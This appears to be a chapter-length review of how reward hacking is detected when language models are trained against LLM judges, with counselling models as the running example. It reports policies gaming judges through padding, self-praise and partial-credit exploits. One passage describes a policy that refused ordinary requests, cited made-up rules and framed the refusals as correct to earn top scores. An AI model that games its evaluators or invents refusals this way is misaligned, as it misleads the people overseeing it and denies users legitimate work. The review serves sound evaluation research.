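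Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how misleading a reused test set can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They then selected 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the label in both sets and built a classifier from them. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, because they had already used that set to choose the attributes.

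Their solution is a *reusable holdout*, an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls access to the held-out data. Applied to checkpoints, it would work as follows:

1. The developer submits a checkpoint, and the algorithm computes its average score on the training items and on the held-out items.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
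3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result and reported accuracy to within about 0.04. Each answer reveals so little about the held-out set that the number of permitted queries can grow exponentially with the set's size, but the number of queries that reveal overfitting can grow only about as fast as the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes this limit.

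Thresholdout's guarantee requires far more data than a counselling study can collect. Under Dwork and colleagues' theorem, checking 20 checkpoints to within 0.1 with 95% confidence and a budget of one requires more than a million held-out items. They say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones, but it still had 10,000 held-out examples. The theorem also assumes independent items from a single population. With 100 clients, a developer is better off setting aside a test set and using it once. Thresholdout also protects only against overfitting to the items. It estimates the average of whatever score the developer supplies, so if that score comes from the training judge, the estimate still includes h.

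## Scoring the same answers with a second judge and without the rubric

Testing on new items cannot reveal h, the undeserved credit a policy earns from habits its training judge overrates. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of other judges score the same answers throughout training, then compare answers without the rubric. With a good training judge, the policy's scores from the panel also improved, but the panel preferred the base model's answers when judging without the rubric.

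### A weak and a strong training judge

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run took its reward from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and another took it from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Everything else stayed the same. The held-out panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both training judges, so GPT-5.4 may miss some of the same errors they do.

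The team chose the two training judges based on how often each agreed with the panel's majority on the base model's answers. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and when it disagreed, it was usually too generous. For 19.8% of all science criteria, it gave credit where the panel did not, and for 4.4% it denied credit that the panel gave.

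With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to a peak of about 0.379, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.302 to 0.357, then slipped to 0.353. Training with the weak judge therefore did improve the policy, but by much less than that judge's own score indicated. With the strong judge, the two rewards rose together.

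GPT-4.1 also scored the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a test with new prompts, new criteria and another judge. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of its gain according to the paper's table of scores (the paper's text gives 25%). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

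### The exploitation rate

A comparison of average rewards does not show which new credits are undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked at individual criteria on 300 test prompts, at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. For each criterion, N is 1 if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it, and w is its weight in the rubric. Summing over all prompts and criteria gives

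exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

Suppose the training judge newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight, and all three panel judges reject 26 of them. The exploitation rate is 26/40, or 0.65. If the 26 rejected criteria each had a weight of 1 and the other 14 each had a weight of 3, the rate would be 26/68, or 0.38, because the undeserved credits would make up less of the new reward.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
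|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The change in the rate is better evidence of training's effect than its level, because a judge makes mistakes even on answers from before training. On the base model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If about 29% of criteria were really met, it credited about 33% in all, and nearly a third of those credits were wrong. The rate at the first checkpoint, 39%, is not much higher.

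The training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward stayed flat, which is hard to explain unless undeserved credits were accumulating. The rising rate alone would not show this, because the rate could also rise if real improvements became rare and the judge's ordinary mistakes made up a larger share of the new credits. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although these policies earned more reward from the panel.

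The panel can be wrong too. The team compared all the judges with medical and science experts, who had marked answers from older GPT-4 models. They measured agreement by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails, so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. So when the panel rejects a credit from the strong judge, an expert might agree with either. The 15–28% in the strong-judge runs is a rate of disagreement and may overstate the real errors. The rise in the weak-judge runs is better evidence, since GPT-4o-mini agreed less with both the experts and the panel.

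### Three kinds of undeserved credit

To find out how the undeserved credits arose, the team gave GPT-5.4 each disputed criterion with the explanations of all four judges and asked it to describe the training judge's mistake in one sentence. They then sorted the descriptions of 53,447 cases into three groups of similar size. The counselling examples here are invented.

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0%). The criterion asks the counsellor to raise both suicidal thoughts and access to means. The reply raises only the thoughts, and the judge credits it in full.
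- *Treating something implied as stated* (34.6%). The criterion requires a reason for keeping a sleep diary. The reply recommends the diary without a reason, and the judge fills one in.
- *Matching the topic instead of the claim* (29.4%). The criterion requires the reply to say that panic attacks peak within minutes. The reply discusses panic attacks in general.

The marking instructions required judges to reject a compound criterion if any part was missing, so the partial credits were failures to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy apparently produced more of the answers that language models already tend to mark too generously, rather than discovering new ways to earn undeserved credit. Because GPT-5.4 was prompted to explain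 why the training judge "was fooled", the method assumed that the panel was right and could not reveal cases where the panel had been too strict.

### The self-internalization gap

A panel of three large models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs only the policy and the rubrics, and no judge at all. They call it the *self-internalization gap*, and they compute it as follows:

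1. Put the rubric for a prompt into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers. Repeat this for 300 prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer when it can see the rubric.
3. Compute the same average for the same answer when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, and take the mean over all the answers.

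Suppose a 200-token answer has a log-probability of −160 with the rubric and −240 without it. The averages are −0.8 and −1.2 per token, so the gap is −0.4. If training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −190, that average becomes −0.95 and the gap shrinks to −0.15. The policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it writes when given the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy's distributions with and without the rubric.

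In the four main runs, the gap and the panel's reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 over the course of training. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer using the weak judge's reward would never have seen a reason to stop. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training reward peaked.

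The signal depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. The team checked this with the panel, which scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine throughout training. Even the base model scored 0.75 with the rubric, about twice what any checkpoint of the weak-judge run scored without it.

The gap cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures progress towards the answers the rubric calls for. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, as it should if the policies were still improving by the rubric's standards. Judges without the rubric did not agree that those policies had improved.

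### Taking the rubric away

The panel compared answers from the base model with answers from the final policy that was trained on medical prompts using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not. The same three models judged both times, so the reversal came from what they were asked to judge.

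A cross-tabulation of 432 of the 500 prompts, leaving out ties and deciding each comparison by majority, shows how often the verdicts conflicted:

| | Base preferred without rubric | Trained preferred without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Base preferred with rubric | 51 | 8 |
| Trained preferred with rubric | 304 | 69 |

On 304 prompts, or 70%, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it. In this table, the trained policy won 86.3% of prompts with the rubric and the base model won 82.2% without it, which differs slightly from the headline figures. The reversal does not depend on the voting rule. When all three judges had to agree, 255 prompts remained, and the percentages rose to 91.4% and 84.7%.

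The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The team repeated the exercise with HealthBench prompts:

| Quality | Medical test prompts: base → trained | HealthBench: base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
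| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The trained policy covered more but did worse on almost everything else. The decline was much smaller on HealthBench, where the base model won only 57% of the comparisons without the rubric. Quality also fell less with a stronger training judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in the medical runs fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model.

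"Rubric-free" is slightly misleading because, although the judges did not see the criteria used in training, their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table and asked for special attention to factual errors. The instructions also said that a long answer with several mistakes should score below a short one with none. This rule favours the base model, whose answers averaged 2,086 characters against 5,778 for the trained policy.

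The scale for factual correctness also counts false claims, not their rate. One or two false claims earn a 5, and five or more earn a 1. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has two false ones and gets a 5, while an answer with 50 claims has five and gets a 1. This could explain part of the trained policy's lower rating. The lower rating still has some justification, because a patient who reads five false statements is worse off than one who reads two, but it doesn't show that the policy knows less medicine.

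### Why the rubrics may have favoured long answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics focused too much on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that forbid something or check whether claims are true accounted for 8.6%. A rubric's writer can list the facts a good answer contains, but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead.

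Training changed the scores as expected from this imbalance. The share of inclusion criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the gain added about 13.4 points to the rubric score and the loss subtracted about 0.2. A policy that adds a paragraph of relevant facts and one false statement will usually raise its score. The largest single rise was in disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

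This evidence is correlational. The team followed 500 prompts through eight checkpoints and found that answers to the same prompt were longer when they met more inclusion criteria, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation for the other criteria was almost exactly zero. Comparing each prompt only with itself removes the effect of some prompts being harder than others. But length and the number of criteria met both grew during training, so they would be correlated whatever the cause. The policy's answers might have become longer for another reason and met more criteria as a result.

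HealthBench doesn't settle the matter either. Its rubrics are better balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion, and the verdicts conflicted less there. But the policy had not trained on those rubrics, so their balance cannot explain why judges without any rubric also found a smaller decline. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew only 1.7 times longer on HealthBench prompts, compared with 2.8 times on the medical test prompts. Testing the effect of the weights would require training two policies on the same prompts, one with the original weights and one with more weight on errors and padding. Mahmoud and colleagues propose such experiments for future work. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between runs may be due to chance.

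Adding up separate marks for each criterion could add to the problem, because each extra fact earns its full weight however long the answer already is. A judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark might stop raising it once an answer is good enough, and could lower it for padding, but the developer would no longer see which criteria had improved. Comparisons of the two methods should also report scores adjusted for length, since a policy that writes twice as much will usually meet more criteria.

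### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows for certain whether the policy is hacking the reward, so it is hard to tell whether a second judge has caught it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, a test environment where they choose in advance what the judge gets wrong. One judge scores each answer against the rubric. Another only checks for a planted feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, and the researchers record the two parts separately. If 60% of answers contain the feature, the average reward is 0.30 too high.

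Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one at a time, in an instruction-following task and a health task based on HealthBench. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases in instruction following and a particular format in health answers, probably because the policy rarely produced them by chance. They dated the onset of hacking using both the inflation of the average reward and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers. They also built a detector, a language model agent that searches the training logs for a change in the answers. It had access to the total reward, but not to its two parts or the identity of the bias.

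| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Best detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

Among answers from the first 60 steps, the odds ratio is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a bad one does. Within each task, the higher the ratio, the sooner hacking began, though there were only three runs per task. A feature that is already more common in good answers spreads along with them at first, and then the extra reward drives its spread. This makes early hacking hard to notice, because the clean score is still rising when it begins.

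The detector found all six cases, and its timing was within 16 steps in five of them. Simpler monitors that read answers one at a time missed three, since a habit can look normal until someone compares early answers with late ones. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias with a large bonus, whereas real judges have many smaller biases.

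On HealthBench, the base model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, but those trained with bonuses for words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2. Hacking therefore reduced the benefit of training but did not always eliminate it. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where a language model compares pairs of answers, the damage often disappeared. The policy that had learned self-praise in the instruction task scored 10.5 there, against 10.3 for the base model and 8.5 for the policy trained without the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing judge favoured the same habits, but the policy may instead have shown the habit less often on those prompts. In either case, removing the rubric was not enough to expose the hacking, and different judges may well be misled by the same answers.

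### Changing the judge and the rubric at once

*Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model at LinkedIn that reads a member's profile and writes a short job-search query. The query should describe transferable qualifications, such as a role and its seniority, and leave out personal details such as the current employer. Qwen3-8B supplied the training reward, using a five-dimension rubric and a scale from −1 to +1. For evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B used a rubric with a sixth dimension, which penalised queries that were too general and refusals to name a role that was clear from the profile. The test profiles came from different countries than the training profiles.

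The best policy gained 0.265 over its starting point on the training judge's scores and 0.111 on the held-out judge's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training judge inflated the gain 2.4 times. That ratio counts a point on either scale as equal, but the policy had less room to improve on the held-out judge's scale, where the starting model scored 0.595, compared with only 0.282 on the training judge's. The policy closed 37% of the distance to a perfect score on the training judge's scale and 27% on the held-out judge's, a ratio of about 1.4.

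In one of the other runs, the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions, which a difference in scale cannot explain. The best policy had been trained with an extra rule, under which a simple program gave −1 to any query that copied six consecutive words, or a range of dates, from the profile. This run used the same algorithm without the rule, and its policy scored 0.092 higher than its starting point with the training judge but 0.036 lower with the held-out judge. The drop is only just larger than the 0.03 margin of error, so it might not be a real change, but the held-out judge's scores clearly show no improvement.

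An earlier rubric did not penalise copying, and the policy trained on it wrote queries averaging 106 characters, against 14 to 18 for the other policies. Qwen3-8B scored those queries −0.815 under the newer rubric, so it could detect copying once its instructions mentioned it.

Liu and colleagues did not separate the effect of the new judge from that of the new rubric. They could have done so by also scoring the answers using the held-out judge with the training rubric and the training judge with the new rubric. They mention that Llama behaved similarly with the training rubric, which suggests that the judge mattered more than the rubric, but they give no figures.

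### Choosing the judges, the rubric and the kind of verdict

If a gain shrinks when a second judge applies the training rubric, the developer should look for a better training judge. A loss under a different rubric, or none, is a reason to rewrite the rubric. A counselling developer needs both tests, since a rubric that lists reflections, open questions and summaries could easily produce a counsellor who never lets the client talk. (The cross-judge checks on therapy models described later mostly keep to written criteria.)

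With several judges, the developer also needs a voting rule. Mahmoud and colleagues required unanimity in both directions, which leaves split votes in neither group:

| Judges crediting the criterion | Credited by majority | Credited by unanimity | Counted as exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 of 3 | yes | no | no |
| 1 of 3 | no | no | no |
| 0 of 3 | no | no | yes |

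Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion prevents one harsh judge from making it look as if the model is hacking, so the exploitation rate is a cautious estimate. In the earlier example with 40 new credits, suppose two of the three judges rejected 6 of the remaining 14. A majority rule would raise the rate from 0.65 to 0.80. But requiring all three judges to accept a criterion hides improvements on which they disagree. Requiring unanimity makes little difference for individual criteria, since each judge agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of the base model's. It matters more for overall preferences, where it left barely half of the prompts.

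A training judge's agreement with a panel of stronger models doesn't fully predict how well a policy will learn from that judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with judges that marked each criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-OSS-120B, which had supplied none of the reward, then scored the results. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, the 0–10 marks produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they agreed less often with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Finer marks produce fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards. With a weaker training judge, the 0–10 marks produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. Many of the differences were small, and the scorer came from the same model family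 as GPT-OSS-20B.

Side-by-side choices can reveal changes that absolute scores miss, as they did for the motivational-interviewing models, but they do not show how large a change is. A preference on 78% of prompts could reflect slight advantages or serious faults in the rejected answers. Seeing the answers together also draws attention to their most obvious difference, which after rubric training is often length. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced these problems by showing each pair in both orders and asking for ratings as well as a winner. An evaluator of a counselling model could also compare only replies of similar length, to test whether length alone explains a preference for the base model.

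## Judges that share errors, and measures that need no judge

A second judge can only reveal that the training judge scored an answer too highly if the second judge does not make the same mistake. If the two judges give a policy similar scores, its answers may be good, or both judges may be overrating them.

The model of a score as quality plus error can be used to estimate how much error a held-out judge misses when it shares the training judge's mistakes. In the earlier example with equal variances, the best of 16 replies scored about 75 on average but had an average quality of 62.5, so error added 12.5 points. Suppose a held-out judge's errors are as large as the training judge's and have a correlation of r with them. If the errors are normal, the held-out judge repeats a fraction r of the 12.5 points on average, and gives those replies an average score of 62.5 + 12.5r. That is 62.5 when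 r = 0, which exposes the whole error, and 70 when r = 0.6, which exposes only 5 of the 12.5 points. A panel of ten judges with r = 0.6 would also give an average of 70, because averaging reduces only the errors that are unrelated to the training judge's.

### A held-out judge that was fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies that misled the held-out judge as well as the training judge. Like Gao and colleagues, they used one model as the standard of quality:

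1. GPT-OSS-120B, the "gold-standard" judge, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. The team trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's, and then had a round of GRPO that rewarded accurate scores.
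3. Three small policies trained on new prompts, with one of these judges supplying the reward.
4. GPT-OSS-120B scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

With non-reasoning judges, the result resembled the earlier gold-model experiment. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

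With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose. The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded the policies had become much better.

The high scores late in training did not reflect better answers. The team read 100 outputs from a Llama policy at that stage, and in each one the policy refused an ordinary request, cited a rule it had made up, and added text that presented the refusal as correct. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused to write it, and GPT-OSS-120B gave the refusal a score of 9. The judge's instructions already told it to mark down answers crafted to win a high score, and more specific warnings did not help. The slow early rise in the gold score may still reflect some real improvement, since the outputs the team describe come from after the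 steep climb.

The routine also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, though only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, whose training judge compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2%. It had learned a related trick of adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer then met. Arena-Hard changed the judge, the prompts and the kind of verdict, and still failed to expose either policy. (The policies that started from Qwen models did less well there.)

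Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. The team measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement when expressed as a percentage:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | failed to reach a high level |
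| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | rose to a high level |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | showed reward hacking |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge learns more from the gold judge's reasoning than from its scores alone. Their results also fit another explanation, that the small judge learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards by imitating it, so an answer that fooled the small judge was likely to fool the gold judge too. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in the training.

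### Where shared errors come from

Language models often make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, since one tempting wrong option could mislead two models that have nothing else in common.

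The team also looked for features that predict agreement. On the Hugging Face data, after accounting for other features, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared company added 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. A strong judge from another company may therefore share many of the first judge's errors.

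Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. This usually overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit on questions that the judge got wrong.

A judge can also favour a policy because the judge helped produce its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each model's answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

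Their leakage score compares two judges' opinions of the same students. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by a fifth, or 20%. The leakage score is the average of this excess for both students. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6%, which corresponds to a split of about 62% to 38% if the average is 50%. The score fell as the link between the judge and the source of the data became weaker:

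| Relation between judge and data source | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Source had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score can miss a bias that two judges share. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. Either those judges had no bias, or they shared a preference for one style and favoured both students equally.

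Style explains part of the leakage. In a later test, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style reduced the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would not help. Leakage was also greater on subjective questions than on questions with a definite answer, so it may be a particular problem in counselling. But training on a judge's preferences with Direct Preference Optimization gave a leakage score of only 5.2%, and the team did not test reinforcement learning.

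The developer of a counselling model may use one other model to write example sessions, draft the rubric and play the clients. An evaluator should list every model that had such a role and choose a held-out judge from outside those models' families. This reduces leakage but does not remove the errors that unrelated models share.

### How many judges a panel is worth

The *effective number* of judges expresses the cost of shared errors. If n judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is

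σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n, so the panel is as precise as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 3/2.2, or about 1.4. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so no number of judges with that correlation can be worth more than 1.7.

Three groups have measured this for real panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for checking product labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose between paired answers from two datasets, RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF.

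| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Small open models, RewardBench | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, RewardBench | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3 | 0.60 | 1.4 |

Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models. If those models' errors were as closely correlated as those of the three recent models, the panel would also be worth about 1.4 judges.

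Unanimous agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. By the same formula, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. This comparison is biased in favour of the humans, because the correct answer was defined as the one most annotators chose, so a mistake made by most of them did not count as an error.

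The evidence on mixing model families is inconsistent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family correlated only slightly more than others, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing strong and weak judges, whose errors on RewardBench correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

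A more independent panel can be less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three recent models alone. The formula describes how much random error averaging removes, using one average correlation for the whole panel. When Hossain and colleagues altered reference labels to simulate a group of judges failing together, the correlation between votes fell, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority verdicts became less reliable.

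Ignoring shared errors can also make a chance difference look real. In one category of RewardBench, the team drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs with ten votes on each. In 28% of the samples, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not. An evaluator with three judges and 88 clients should likewise average the judges' marks for each client and analyse 88 differences.

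Measuring the correlation between judges' errors requires some answers with trustworthy marks, which for counselling would have to come from clinicians. The sample should include replies from late in training, because two judges may disagree about many ordinary replies and still both overrate the kind of reply that training has made common.

### The probability of what people said

A policy cannot flatter or mislead a test that never asks a judge for an opinion. One such test takes real conversations that the policy has not seen and measures how probable it considers the next thing a person said. For a reply y of T tokens (words or parts of words) after a conversation x, the average log-probability is

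(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of a reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average log probability is (−0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30)/3, or −1.54. A figure closer to zero means that the reply was more likely, per token, under the model.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) used this measure to check a policy trained with a judge. The policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, generated the next turn in everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared each generated turn with the real one and gave up to 2 points in total for similarity of meaning and completeness. In one version, the policy wrote out its reasoning before replying.

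The judge's reward rose throughout training, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the probability of the real replies fell. The team also trained two models directly on the real replies, one with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The other wrote out its reasoning first, and training rewarded reasoning that made the real reply more probable. Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

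| Model | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | no wins |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | no wins |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting the reply | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If these are averages per token, the base model typically gave each token of a real reply a probability of about 2.8%. The judge-trained policy gave 1.2% without reasoning and 0.004% with it, and the supervised fine-tuned model gave 18%. The judge-trained policies wrote long, effusive replies that repeatedly reassured the user. Other exploits during training included copying earlier turns and offering several replies in parentheses. These exploits all worked less well when Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge, so a stronger second judge would probably have caught some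 of the problem.

The human comparisons give a clear result for the judge-trained policies but not for the others. The 2.5-point difference between the two best models could easily be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning beat the base model by 10.75 points, which is about 2.2 standard errors if the annotators' 200 verdicts are independent and 1.5 if the two annotators' verdicts on each reply count as one.

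Log-probability resists gaming because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. A model cannot raise the probability of every reply, and it does not know which one the person gave. If p is the distribution of people's replies and q is the model's, the expected log-probability of a whole reply is

−H(p) − KL(p ∥ q)

where H(p), the entropy, measures how varied people's replies are. The model controls only the KL divergence, which is zero when q equals p. Suppose 70% of people would answer a remark with a question and 30% with sympathy. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an expected score of −0.61, whereas one that gives 95% to the question gets −0.93. Being overconfident about the most common reply lowers the score.

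The same property makes the measure a poor guide to quality on its own, because a good reply can differ from the one a person gave. If a counselling policy always opened with the same excellent question, it would assign a probability near zero to a transcript in which the counsellor opened with a reflection. Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of a model's replies, so the log-probability of the human replies is likely to fall somewhat even when the model's replies improve. Replying better than the people in the transcripts also doesn't raise a policy's score, although annotators fairly often preferred the base model to the real speaker. An evaluator could ask clinicians to write several good replies to each client and check whether the policy assigns a high probability to at least some of them.

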